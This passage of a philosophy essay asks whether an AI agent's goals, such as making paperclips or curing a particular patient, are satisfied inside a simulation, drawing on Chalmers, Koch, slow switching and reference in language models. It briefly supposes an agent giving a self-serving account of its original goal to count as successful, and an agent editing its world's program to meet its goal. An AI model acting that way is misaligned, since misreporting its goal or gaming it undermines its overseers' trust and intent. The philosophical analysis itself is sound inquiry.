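Some critics think that virtual objects belong to a fiction. Beisbart compares them with the objects in scientific simulations. Cosmologists run programs that track particles of dark matter as gravity pulls them into clumps, and they call the clumps galaxies. Beisbart argues that if a cat seen through a headset is a real digital object, so is each simulated galaxy, even though the cosmologists wear no headsets and can't intervene once the program is running. Massless levers and particles without size would have to be real too, since scientists also simulate these.

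He adds that whether a program contains virtual objects might depend on how people interpret it. A computer can estimate a shape's area by picking points at random and counting how many fall inside the shape. We could describe this as a simulation of someone throwing pebbles, but it would be strange if that description created virtual pebbles.

Beisbart also doubts that we can find the cat in the hardware. A typical computer has few processors, none of which works only on the cat, and he thinks that conventions of interpretation link the machine's physical states to the cat. He prefers to say that the computer describes an imagined cat. He compares this to a game described by the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which children treat tree stumps as bears. The stumps make it true in the game that there are thirty bears in the wood, even though it has no real bears.

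Chalmers had already replied to a similar worry, that no precise set of bits is a virtual chair. No precise part of the quantum wavefunction is an ordinary chair either, but chairs exist at a higher level, and he thinks virtual chairs could as well. If we reject virtual chairs because we can't find them in the hardware, we should have doubts about ordinary chairs too. His account of computation also helps, because it requires a causal pattern in the machine, not just a convention for reading its states. In *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), he responds to Beisbart and other critics by clarifying what he takes digital objects and data structures to be.

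Even if Beisbart is right about what follows from Chalmers's view, a cosmologist who runs one of these programs has not made a galaxy, because there can be a digital object for each simulated galaxy without any of them being a galaxy. Koch's *Chalmers on virtual reality* discusses this difference using the five marks of reality in *Reality+*: a thing exists, has causal powers, does not depend on anyone's mind, is roughly as we believe it to be, and is a genuine instance of its kind. Chalmers thinks that objects in a lifelong simulation have all five. A Rolex seen through a headset usually has only the first four, because genuine Rolexes are physical watches.

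Koch accepts Chalmers's view of lifelong simulations but thinks that four marks are not enough to make an object in a temporary simulation real. Suppose two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out a rescue. The actors exist, have causal powers and don't depend on anyone's imagination, and adults watching them are under no illusion. But the rescue is fictional. If a bystander says that Gandalf has just saved Frodo, Koch takes this to mean that the actors are doing something that counts as a rescue in the story. Similarly, "There are ten paperclips on the virtual bench" could mean that the computer is in a state that counts as ten paperclips in a fiction.

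Chalmers argues that virtual objects must be digital objects because only digital objects have the causal powers we attribute to virtual ones. Koch replies that this reasoning would also prove that an actor playing Gandalf is Gandalf, since only the actor has the causal powers we attribute to Gandalf in the performance.

If the workshop agent wants paperclips, only genuine ones satisfy its goal. Chalmers and Koch agree that the virtual paperclips in a temporary simulation are not genuine, so their disagreement about the word "real" doesn't affect whether the goal is satisfied. Beisbart's doubts about the hardware could matter more, because a computer stores the objects in a lifelong simulation in the same way as those in a temporary one. He also asks whether a virtual cat is still the same cat after someone stops the program and restarts it. This question matters for the hospital agent, because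 its goal requires that the patient who recovers is the one who fell ill.

### Discovering a simulation and building one

On Chalmers's view, a program can contain paperclips when it generates the world of an agent that has always lived in a simulation, while the same program contains none when it runs on a computer in an unsimulated agent's workshop. This seems inconsistent, but his view allows it because he holds that we can know a priori, without investigating the world, that space is whatever plays the space role, but that this claim is not necessary, meaning it does not hold in every possible situation.

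Water works the same way. If we discover that XYZ has always filled our lakes, we have discovered that water is XYZ. But if H₂O fills them, then water is H₂O, and it would still have been H₂O if XYZ had filled the lakes instead. We use the role to identify which liquid in our own world the word "water" refers to, and we use the word for that same liquid when we describe other possible worlds, even if something else fills the lakes there.

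On this view, called realizer functionalism, the word refers to whatever actually plays the role, and not to other things that could play it. Chalmers points out that the view allows something in another possible world to play the space role without being space. Peacocke's pitch example, as he originally presented it, therefore doesn't threaten the view. Extending the view to paperclips gives the following results.

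| Supposition | If it turns out to be true | If it had been true, although it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ fills the lakes | Water is XYZ | Water would still have been H₂O |
| The workshop agent has always lived in a simulation | Its paperclips consist of bits, and it has made ten | It would have made ten virtual paperclips and no paperclips |

Suppose the agent has bent ten lengths of wire when its programmers contact it and prove that its whole world is a simulation. The agent has always used "paperclip" for whatever plays the paperclip role in its workshop, so it has now learned that paperclips are made of bits. Ten new ones still exist, which satisfies its goal.

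The programmers may say that the agent has made only virtual paperclips. They are also right, because their word "paperclip" refers to bent metal. Chalmers describes this as a difference between looking at a simulation from the inside and from the outside, where the same words refer to different things. The agent's success depends on what its own goal is about. If that goal somehow got its content from the programmers' word, the agent has failed.

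Now suppose the agent lives in an unsimulated workshop and writes a program that simulates ten paperclips on a bench. It already uses the word "paperclip" for the bent metal things around it, and writing the program doesn't change what the word refers to. However detailed the simulation is, the agent has made no paperclips. If it had always lived in the program, it would have called the simulated things paperclips, but its goal doesn't depend on how it would have used the word.

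*Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, by Chalmers, separates three questions that are easy to confuse. If I am in a simulation, do I have hands? If I were in a simulation, would I have hands? If I were in a simulation, would the sentence "I have hands" be true in the language I used there? On his view, the answers are yes, no and yes, assuming for the second question that I am not actually in a simulation. An agent whose goal was to make its sentence "Ten new paperclips exist" true could succeed by changing what the sentence means, but this would not help an agent that wants paperclips.

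Chalmers thinks that when the simulated and unsimulated agents say "Ten new paperclips exist," their sentences still share one kind of content, the primary intension, which does not depend on their surroundings. Roughly, it is true if there are ten new things that play the paperclip role in the speaker's world. The sentence also has a secondary intension, which concerns bits for the simulated agent and bent metal for the unsimulated one. In the world an agent actually lives in, the sentence has the same truth value on either intension, so the simulated agent has succeeded and the unsimulated agent that only wrote a program has failed, whichever is used. The two can differ only when the agent considers how things might have been.

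Someone could reject realizer functionalism for paperclips and say that anything that plays the paperclip role, in any possible world, is a paperclip. The programmed paperclips might then count, although they would hold only virtual sheets together. This view is fairly plausible for some kinds of thing, such as calculators.

On the realizer view, an agent that learns it has always lived in a simulation still can't meet its goal of making paperclips by programming simulated ones. The programmed ones would consist of bits, as its own paperclips do, perhaps on the same outer computer, but that wouldn't make them paperclips. The agent's word "paperclip" refers to the things that play the paperclip role in its own world, so the programmed ones would be virtual paperclips to it, just as its own are to people outside the simulation.

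## Does it matter where the agent learned its concepts?

An agent's word "paperclip" may refer to whatever plays the paperclip role in its own world. If so, it is unclear what the word refers to after the agent changes worlds, because either world might count as its own. Many AI systems tested in simulations are in roughly this position, since they learned their words from human writing before they encountered the simulation. Philosophers first worked on this problem with human examples.

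### The brain that moved yesterday

Suppose a woman grows up among trees and learns the word "tree" there. One night, a scientist moves her brain to a vat without her noticing. In the morning she seems to see an oak outside and thinks "There's a tree". A brain that had always been in the vat might be right to think this, but she is wrong, because her word still refers to trees and there is no tree in front of her. Putnam's argument about vats assumes this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After such a move, a person's sentences keep their old contents "at least for a while", so "I have hands" would be false if she said it.

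Most of her new beliefs about her surroundings are false, but *Brains in a Vat and Memory* (Kraft 2020) points out that a recent move into a vat doesn't threaten beliefs about the past. She really did climb trees as a child. Likewise, if someone moves the hospital agent into a simulation halfway through a case, it correctly believes that the patient arrived on Monday with pneumonia but wrongly believes that the fever went down on Thursday. Its goal is about the patient who arrived on Monday, and the simulated recovery doesn't help that patient.

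Kraft thinks that people have plenty of evidence that they were not recently put in a vat. Nobody could keep a brain alive in one for long enough, the project would cost a great deal, and the kidnapping itself would be difficult. Some philosophers, including Putnam in later work, agree that our knowledge of medical technology rules out recent envatment, while others consider it as serious a threat as a lifetime in a vat. Either way, very little of this evidence is available to an AI. Copying a program into a simulated environment requires no surgery and may cost very little, and developers have an obvious reason to do it, since they want to find out how the program behaves.

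Kraft also describes an alien species that controls its population by lottery, puts the losers in vats, and changes all their memories of the world so that they never learn they lost. A loser might believe that brains are grey and weigh about three pounds when they are really blue and weigh twenty. Kraft argues that the loser is still thinking about brains, because the procedure changes beliefs but leaves the old causal connections intact. Testers could similarly give an AI a fabricated case history. The agent's word "patient" would still refer to patients, however many false things it believed about them.

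### Slow switching

It is less clear what the woman's word refers to if she stays in the vat for forty years. Philosophers usually discuss this with Twin Earth, where XYZ replaces water. Someone moves Oscar there from Earth, and he never notices. As PhilPapers' *externalism and slow switching* summarizes the case, his word "water" still denotes H₂O just after the move, but externalists often say that it comes to denote XYZ over time.

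Tyler Burge discussed such cases in 1988, and Paul Boghossian used them the following year in an argument about memory. Richardson's *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* describes the dispute as one about whether externalism allows people to know their own thoughts without investigating their surroundings. But to know what a moved agent is aiming at, we also need to know whether and when its words change their reference.

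After many years Oscar, like Toscar, uses "water" for the XYZ around him, which is the reason to expect a change. On Jane Heal's account, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, people remember particular samples of water and judge whether something else should be called "water" by its resemblance to them. A switch occurs when samples from the new planet have taken over this role. In the first few days, Oscar would explain what he means by "water" with a mixture of old and new samples, such as what he bathed in last week and what is in this glass. Heal's account explains why the change is gradual, but not when it is complete.

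Philosophers also disagree about what the change consists of. On the usual interpretation, a concept of XYZ replaces Oscar's concept of water. Burge, Boghossian and others think instead that he keeps the first concept and gains a second. On this view, he uses "water" in the old sense when he recalls his childhood and in the new sense when he orders a drink, but he cannot tell the two senses apart. Others suggest that he acquires a single concept that covers both liquids, or that there is no fact about which concept he is using.

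The choice affects what he remembers. Heal considers Oscar saying that he now drinks only water but drank water with gin many years ago. His first "water" seems to be about the XYZ in his glass. If the second means the same, he claims to have drunk XYZ with gin, which he never did. But we could just as well start from the second "water", which seems to be about the H₂O he drank on Earth. If the first also means H₂O, he is wrong about what he drinks now. Heal thinks either interpretation may be appropriate, depending on our purposes. De Sá Pereira (2016) argues in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism* for the general rule that a person's environment when remembering fixes the content of the memory.

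### Goals formed before the move

These philosophers discuss memories, but a goal formed before a move seems to raise the same problem. Suppose the workshop agent accepts its goal in an ordinary workshop, and someone then moves it to a simulation, where it works for years before bending ten lengths of simulated wire. The agent has succeeded if its concept of a paperclip has changed and its goal takes its content from its current concept, but not if the goal keeps its original content, as Oscar's childhood memories do on Burge's view.

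A debt works in the second way. A man who owes his London neighbour ten pounds and moves to Cairo may eventually use "pound" for the Egyptian currency, but he still owes ten British pounds, and the neighbour can insist on what they agreed. If an agent formed its goal alone, there may be no one to hold it to the original meaning. But if people gave it the goal, they can reasonably object that they asked for bent metal, even if the agent's words have since changed meaning.

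Sanford Goldberg's proposals about beliefs suggest another way to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that we normally interpret Oscar by his present surroundings, unless Oscar has only just arrived. There may also be an exception when Oscar means to report a particular event that happened on Earth. Goldberg thinks this intention is enough to override the rule if Oscar would reject the Twin Earth interpretation on learning about the switch. By the same test, if the hospital agent learned about the move and said it had meant the patient in the original ward, its goal would still be about that patient. It is harder to predict what the workshop agent would say, since it never had particular paperclips in mind. An agent that wants to count as successful would also have a reason to give whichever answer makes success easier, so its answer after the fact may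 be poor evidence of its original goal.

Slow switching also affects when the origin-world and surrounding-world readings disagree. They disagree about an agent that has recently moved into a simulation. But if its concepts later come to refer to things in the simulation, the simulation becomes their origin world, and the two readings agree about any goal the agent forms from then on. They can still disagree about a goal it formed before the move, if that goal kept its old content.

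### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text and can then produce text of its own. Some language models learn only from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare such a model to a very intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus learns to use the word "coconut" perfectly, but they argue that it doesn't know what the word means, because it can't connect the word to anything in the world. If a model's words refer to nothing, it makes no sense to ask whether its word "patient" refers to a real patient or a simulated one.

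Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that externalism gives more reason to think a language model's words refer. They describe Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely says that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though he knows nothing else that would distinguish Peano from Gödel. His word "Peano" refers to Peano because it was passed down to him from people who used it for Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence got the word in the same way, which suggests that its word refers to Peano too.

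Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the model's word refers. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. But they deny that isolation rules out reference. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging messages with people outside. If he learned to converse normally, they expect most of us would say he could refer to Peano.

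The question about intentions comes from Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which someone first gives a name to a thing and others then pass the name on. Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no intentions but argues that their words can refer anyway. He thinks the intention is needed only to keep a new speaker's use of a name in line with earlier use. Developers build language models to use words as the training texts do, and Koch thinks this also keeps the models' use in line with earlier use. Once a speaker has learned a name, he argues, its reference stays the same unless the speaker forms a contrary intention, which a model without intentions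 can't do. He extends the argument from names to a much wider class of words.

### Why a word's history may not be enough

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But that history also involves oxygen, which is in every sample of water, so it cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

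An externalist could add that we defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water". Ostertag answers that chemists use the word in several ways. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept ordinary water, but one studying the effects of isotopes may need something more specific. To defer to the right use, we need some way of picking it out, but the simple appeal to history was supposed to make such abilities unnecessary.

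Ostertag accepts that there is no barrier in principle to language models' words referring if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers. He doubts that either condition holds. The oxygen problem may be less serious for Koch's account, because the people who wrote the training texts were already using "water" for water and the model only has to take over their use. The remaining disagreement is about whether a training procedure can substitute for an intention.

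The missing intentions might instead belong to the people who made the model. The hands of a clock indicate the hour because the clockmaker meant them to, even though the clock has no intentions of its own. On this view, a model's word "patient" refers to patients because the developers meant the model to produce ordinary English. This usually gives the same result as inheritance from the training texts, but it might not in a test environment, because the person who wrote the simulated ward may have meant "the patient" to stand for something in the program. Defenders of the view then have to specify whether the developers' intentions or the tester's take priority.

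### What "the patient" denotes in a test

Suppose a tester puts a language model in charge of a simulated hospital ward and tells it to make sure that the patient recovers. If the model inherited the word "patient" from human usage, the word refers to people under medical care. The simulation contains no such people, so "the patient" does not refer to the simulated patient, and a better reading on the fever chart does not satisfy the goal. Externalism supports the view that a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation can achieve its goals there, because its words refer to simulated things. But it counts against success here, because the model's words got their reference outside the test.

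Ostertag's objection does little to change this. Oxygen is a problem because it has been present throughout the history of "water". The simulated patient was not part of the history of "patient" before the test, so it is like XYZ on Earth, and Ostertag allows that history can explain why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ. If he is right to doubt that models' words refer at all, "patient" still doesn't refer to the simulated patient. However, people also write about simulated patients, such as the mannequins nurses practise on, so the training texts may leave some uncertainty about what the word covers.

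Names are more complicated, as when the tester calls the simulated patient Mrs Okafor. Koch thinks a chatbot could pick up a name from a user's message and use it to refer to whatever the user refers to, though in most current systems only for that conversation, because they don't add users' messages to their training data. If the tester uses "Mrs Okafor" for a structure in the program, the model may refer to that structure too. But "recovers" keeps its inherited meaning, and a structure in a program can't recover from pneumonia because it doesn't have pneumonia.

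If the tester made Mrs Okafor up, the name may refer to nobody, and the hospital agent's goal might then have no satisfaction condition. The workshop agent's goal would not have this problem, because "Ten new paperclips exist" is meaningful even when nobody has made any.

A tester can avoid the problem by telling the model that, for this exercise, "patient" means the simulated patient and "recovers" means that certain numbers return to their normal range. If the model adopts these definitions, it can really succeed. But the test then shows how the model behaves when its goal is about a simulation, which may not be what the tester wanted to know.

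All of this assumes that the model's goal has the same content as the words that state it. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, argue only about what words refer to, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. The assumption is fairly natural when the goal comes from a written instruction, but less safe when training has given the model a goal that nobody put into words.

### Agents with different histories

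An agent's training can connect its concepts to a simulation in several ways, and much depends on whether the agent keeps learning. Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Some agents' weights stay fixed after training, while others' keep changing.

Koch describes a disagreement among causal theorists about how names change their reference. Kripke's theory implies that a name keeps its reference unless someone intends to use it differently. Gareth Evans objected that names sometimes change their reference without anyone intending it. He proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, and that this source can change as the speaker gets new information. Michael Devitt's theory also allows a name to acquire new causal connections to the world. The table extends these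 theories from names to the word or concept "paperclip", and assumes that an AI's words can refer.

| Agent | On Kripke's theory | On Evans's or Devitt's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only in simulated environments, without human language | Simulated paperclips | Simulated paperclips |
| Trained on human text, then tested in a simulation with fixed weights | Paperclips | Paperclips, unless information from the test comes to dominate within a session |
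| Trained on human text, then continues learning in a simulation | Paperclips, unless something changes the intended use | Possibly simulated paperclips, after enough learning |

The agent trained only in simulations resembles the lifelong inhabitant until somebody connects it to a robot arm in a real workshop. It then has the woman's problem in reverse. Its concept still refers to simulated paperclips, so ten real steel paperclips don't satisfy its goal, although they are exactly what its owners wanted. One might reply that its concept was connected to real paperclips all along because the programmers copied the simulated ones from them, just as people can think about dodos after seeing only drawings. But those people have usually also heard the word "dodo" from someone who used it for the bird, whereas nobody told this agent what the simulated objects were copies of.

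A language model with fixed weights has little opportunity for slow switching. On Heal's account, the agent has to remember samples from its new surroundings and use them as a standard, and a model that starts each test afresh can't accumulate them. A notes file kept between sessions might change this. After years of notes about simulated paperclips, most of the information the agent consults about paperclips could come from the simulation, although its weights would still come from training on human text.

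The agent that keeps learning is the hardest case. Developers produce one if they train a model on text and then adjust its weights by trial and error in simulated workshops. Koch's argument for inherited reference relied on training that makes the model use words as people do, and he allows that developers could instead train a system to depart from human usage. Rewarding an agent for handling simulated paperclips might gradually cause such a departure without anyone intending it. The agent's concept of a paperclip could then come to refer to the simulated objects, even on an account like Koch's. But the training might only teach the agent skills that it would also use on real paperclips. Its concept would then still refer to real ones, just as "runway" still refers to real runways when used by a pilot who has spent more hours in a flight simulator than in the air.

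## Do different goals get different answers?

The same simulation can satisfy one goal and not another. Suppose an agent in a simulated workshop writes a correct proof of a theorem in a notebook and also makes paperclips. Its goal of proving the theorem is satisfied, since a mathematician outside could copy the proof from the computer's memory and publish it, but its goal of making paperclips is not, since nobody outside could use the simulated paperclips to hold papers together.

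Chalmers holds that only some kinds of thing have genuine virtual versions. Breil, in *It's real. All the way down*, reports two examples from Chalmers's *Reality+*: a virtual library is a library, but a virtual cat is not a cat, because a real cat consists of flesh and bones. Grabarczyk (2024), in *What Is Real in Virtual Reality?*, adds clocks and calculators to the kinds whose virtual versions are genuine.

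The table gives verdicts for agents that seem to have achieved their goals inside a simulation. The first column of verdicts applies if Chalmers is right about lifelong simulations, and the second applies if the agent's words still refer to what they referred to outside.

| Goal | Agent in a lifelong simulation | Agent that learned its concepts outside |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or a calculation | Satisfied | Satisfied |
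| Payment of a debt | Satisfied, if the simulated people have the attitudes that money requires | Not satisfied if the creditor is outside, unless the creditor accepts the payment |
| Ten new iron paperclips | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| The recovery of a particular patient | Satisfied, if it is the same simulated patient | Not satisfied |
| Somebody's relief from pain | Satisfied only if a conscious being was in pain and now feels better | The same |
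| An end to all pain | Not satisfied while anyone outside is in pain, if "all" has no limits | The same |

### Calculations, doors and money

According to Juul, Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real one because it performs calculations. Juul objects that nobody has made a virtual desktop calculator that also works as a paperweight, opens bottles and spreads marmalade on toast. These missing uses matter if the goal is to own an ordinary desktop calculator, but not if the goal is only to add up a column of figures.

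A simulated calculation may satisfy a goal even on the base-reality reading. When a simulated calculator adds two numbers, the computer running the simulation processes them. If that computer is in base reality, the calculation takes place there too. But simulating a paperclip doesn't produce a physical paperclip in base reality.

A virtual version of something defined by its function is not always genuine. Declos suggests in *Virtual properties* that a door is a movable barrier that lets people into or out of an enclosed space, and that a virtual door does something closely analogous in a virtual environment. But a virtual door won't let anybody out of a real room. The calculator differs because its function is to turn some numbers into others, and numbers are the same inside and outside the simulation. A door's function concerns bodies and walls, so it still matters which bodies and walls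 the goal is about.

Money falls somewhere between the two. Grabarczyk distinguishes two meanings of "real", physical and genuine. A bank balance is genuine money although it isn't a physical object, and Monopoly money is physical but not genuine. Chalmers likewise argues in *Finding meaning in the virtual world* that someone who loses money trading Bitcoin suffers a real loss. So consisting of data doesn't disqualify simulated money from being genuine.

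Isolation may disqualify it. Grabarczyk describes two children talking through toy phones that really transmit their voices but connect only to each other. He still calls them toys, partly because they aren't connected to the telephone network. Similarly, if the hospital agent owes a real supplier a hundred pounds and pays a simulated one, it still owes the real supplier the money.

An article from IEET, a technology ethics organisation, describes the philosopher John Searle's view that money cannot exist without human minds. On that view, a simulation whose inhabitants have no minds might contain prices and balances but no money. *Against virtual inflationism* argues that only social or rule-governed things can have real virtual versions. Virtual calculations and payments could then be real, but virtual paperclips could not, even in a lifelong simulation. This conflicts with Chalmers's structuralism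 about the physical world.

### Things that must be made of something

If the goal specifies iron paperclips, the objects must be made of iron as well as function as paperclips. Champagne classifies a holographic tiger as a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger. Similarly, for an agent that learned the word "iron" from people outside the simulation, a simulated iron paperclip is a kind of data structure, so it doesn't satisfy the goal. For an agent that has always lived in the simulation, "iron" refers to whatever plays the role of iron in its world, so requiring iron doesn't change the answer.

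Breil reports that Chalmers suggests something that doesn't seem to be a real cat now could count as one if our concepts shifted. Such a shift wouldn't help an agent asked for iron today, because the person who asked wanted the metal.

*Book review reality by David Chalmers* raises a practical problem with counting virtual materials as real. Someone who does so seems committed to mining and refining virtual minerals, because that is how one gets minerals in the virtual world. But anyone with access to the computer can add the minerals by editing the saved file. The effort then depends on the length of the shortest program that makes the change, and may have little to do with how hard mining is.

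Changing a file doesn't help an agent whose goal is about iron outside the simulation, because the file contains no more iron than before. But suppose an agent that has always lived in a simulation gains access to the program running its world and adds ten paperclips to its bench. If they slide over paper and grip it as other paperclips there do, then on Chalmers's view they are paperclips. They satisfy the goal its designers gave it, which requires only that ten new paperclips exist, though the designers might object that they wanted the agent to bend wire. If the agent wrote a separate simulation instead, the paperclips in it would be only virtual.

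### This patient and no other

The hospital agent's goal is about a particular person, which makes it harder to satisfy than a goal about a kind of thing. Grabarczyk discusses Chalmers's example of a computer game in which the player kills a virtual Adolf Hitler. However good the simulation is, the virtual Hitler isn't Hitler. Likewise, if the agent's goal is about Mrs Okafor, who lies in a real ward, the recovery of a virtual Mrs Okafor doesn't satisfy it.

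Suppose the hospital scans the patient so thoroughly that the simulation reproduces every cell, and the agent cures the simulated version. The original patient may still have a fever. One individual can't be both recovered and ill at the same time, so the simulated patient is a second individual, even if she remembers being admitted on Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive as a copy after the original died, but that dispute doesn't apply here because the original is still alive and ill.

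If an agent has always lived in a simulation, its goal is about the simulated patient it has been treating. The agent therefore fails if the program deletes that patient overnight and puts a healthy duplicate in the bed, just as it would fail in an ordinary hospital if someone swapped the patient for a healthy identical twin.

Some goals that name a person can be met inside a simulation, such as reporting to the person who gave the order. Chalmers points out that a family gathering over Zoom is a real family gathering. Similarly, an agent that speaks to an avatar has reported to its employer if the employer controls the avatar, but not if a program is imitating the employer.

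### Whether the simulated patient feels anything

People usually want a patient to recover partly because being ill feels bad. If the goal is to relieve pain, the answer depends on whether anyone was in pain, and a simulated patient might have been.

Chalmers defends a principle that makes this possible in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. It holds that two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He imagines replacing the neurons of a person in pain one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did. The person keeps saying "That hurts." If the finished system felt nothing, either the pain disappeared suddenly with a single chip, or it faded while the person, thinking clearly, remained convinced that it was as sharp as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible,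 so he concludes that the pain stays.

This argument applies to a simulation that reproduces the patient's brain in detail. A training simulator that stores a temperature, a blood count and a list of complaints isn't organized like a brain, so the argument gives no reason to think it feels anything. The case is less clear if a language model writes the patient's lines. Chalmers is unsure what sort of mental states such systems might have, and he can't rule out that sophisticated systems could behave just like people without being conscious.

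Other critics reject the premise that virtual minds are possible. *Reality Minus*, in The New Atlantis, calls this a "fabulous notion" and complains that once we grant it, most of Chalmers's questions about virtual life stop being interesting. If virtual minds are impossible, nothing the hospital agent does for a simulated patient relieves any pain, even if the agent has always lived in the simulation. Its goal could still be satisfied if "recovers" means only that the infection clears.

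Goals about pain therefore get a different answer from goals about iron. Chalmers is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness, so he can't say that whatever plays the role of pain in the simulation is pain. But if a simulated patient does feel pain, it is pain in the same sense as ours, and relieving it counts toward the goal even for an agent that learned the word "pain" outside the simulation.

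A goal about the patient's welfare might require less than this. In his summary of *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that a being must be conscious to matter morally but needn't have emotions or feel pleasure and pain. He calls a conscious being without such feelings a Vulcan. On this view, a simulated Vulcan patient would matter morally, but an agent whose only goal was to relieve pain would have no pain to relieve.

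### Helton's objection about other minds

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulation raises a serious doubt about whether other people have minds. She worries about solipsistic simulations, which contain one real mind among apparent people who have none. The people who run simulations might prefer this kind because it takes fewer resources or because it avoids creating beings who suffer. If many simulations are like this, someone who suspects they live in a simulation should take seriously the possibility that nobody around them has a mind. Helton thinks structuralism won't remove this doubt, though it may show that the simulation contains objects such as tables.

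She adds that many people value knowledge of other people far more than other kinds of knowledge. They would lose that knowledge in a solipsistic simulation, so discovering that they live in a simulation could be very bad news.

Chalmers accepts much of this. He agrees that structuralism does little to rule out zombies, beings that behave as we do but have no conscious experience. He thinks the laws of nature don't allow a zombie with exactly our functional organization, but he isn't certain. He also suggests that we can use our own case to infer the laws connecting physical states to experience, then apply those laws to others. He doubts that a simulation could contain people who behave normally but have no mental states at all, since some mental states may consist in the right functional organization. A machine that instead stored a response to every possible conversation would need too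 many entries for anyone to build it.

His main reply is to count conscious beings rather than simulations. Suppose there is one ordinary simulation with a billion conscious inhabitants, and a million solipsistic simulations, each with one conscious inhabitant and 999,999,999 zombies. The solipsistic simulations contain only a million conscious beings in total, so the ordinary simulation contains a thousand times as many. A conscious person who has no other evidence should therefore expect to be in the ordinary simulation, among other conscious people.

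This reply depends on the person knowing that they are conscious. Suppose each of these simulations also contains one hospital agent, which is not conscious and can't tell which simulation it is in. Of the 1,000,001 hospital agents, a million work among zombies. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be any of them, the same numbers that reassure the person should make it almost certain that its patient feels nothing. The numbers are invented, but developers who want to test a medical AI do have an ethical reason to avoid creating patients who suffer.

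Chalmers also questions Helton's emphasis on knowledge. He imagines someone who believes without good reason that other people have minds, and happens to be right. This seems to him only slightly worse than knowing it, and far better than living among zombies. He concludes that the existence of the other minds matters most. Likewise, the hospital agent can relieve a patient's pain without learning whether the patient was conscious. But an agent choosing between two treatments still has to estimate whether either will relieve any pain.

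### Goals about how much there is

Making ten paperclips involves only a small part of the world, but some goals depend on everything that exists, such as making as many paperclips as possible or ensuring that nobody is in pain. If an agent with such a goal is in a simulation that runs inside a larger world, it could correctly count every paperclip or person in pain within the simulation and still miss those outside it.

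Whether things outside a simulation count toward an agent's goal depends on what the goal is about. For an agent that has always lived in the simulation, "paperclip" refers to certain things made of bits, so bent metal outside adds nothing to its total, though a larger computer might allow its world to hold more paperclips. If the agent wants nobody to be in pain, people outside do count, because their pain is the same sort of state as pain inside. Learning that it lives in a simulation could therefore show this agent that it is much further from achieving its goal than it thought.

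We often leave limits unstated. Someone who says "Everyone has gone home" usually means everyone in the office. If "Nobody is in pain" means nobody in this hospital, pain outside the simulation is as irrelevant as pain in the hospital across town. It's harder to say what an agent's designers meant by "nobody in the world" if they never considered that there might be more than one world.

How much of a goal is achieved can also depend on how many of the simulated people are conscious. In one of Chalmers's solipsistic simulations, where at most one person is conscious, an agent that wants to relieve the suffering of a billion people might successfully treat the whole population but relieve the suffering of at most one person.

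### What the goal refers to and what the agent cares about

A woman buys "Tom's sausages" every week and looks forward to them. One day the butcher tells her they have always contained horse. The name still refers to the same sausages, so she has been getting what she asked for, but she may stop wanting them.

The workshop agent could be in a similar position when its programmers prove that its world is a simulation. Even if Chalmers is right that it has achieved its goal, it might go on making paperclips, lose interest in them as the woman did in the sausages, or form a new goal about the bent metal outside, which its old word never referred to. We can use a theory of reference to decide whether the old goal was satisfied, but the theory is compatible with all three responses.

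Chalmers's defence of virtual life doesn't close this gap either. He argues that life in a rich virtual world is about as valuable as ordinary life, because both are about as valuable as life on a newly terraformed planet, one that people have made habitable. Even if he is right, his argument concerns what is worth wanting, and an agent may want something else. He also notes that gardeners, mathematicians and explorers may get much of the value in their lives from things other than people. A mathematician who learned that her world was virtual would still have her theorems, but someone who lived for his children would first want to know whether they were conscious.

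### The experience machine

The best evidence about how people respond to such a discovery comes from a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. Once connected, you would think the experiences were real. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel.

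Most people do refuse. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84 per cent of the students he asked would not connect. But status quo bias could also explain this. People tend to prefer their present situation simply because they are already in it, and connecting means giving it up.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life so far has come from an experience machine, to which someone connected them by mistake. They can return to reality, or stay and have the memory of the conversation erased. De Brigard varied what the stranger told them about their life outside the machine.

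| What the stranger says about life outside | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 per cent |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87 per cent |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 per cent |

Most of the prisoners chose to stay, which suggests that contact with reality doesn't matter more to people than everything else. Weijers's figure implies that about 16 per cent of people would enter the machine, while about half of De Brigard's students would stay in it if no prison awaited them outside. Status quo bias could explain much of that difference, although the two studies used different stories and different students. But that bias can't explain why the other half of De Brigard's students chose to leave the only life they had known.

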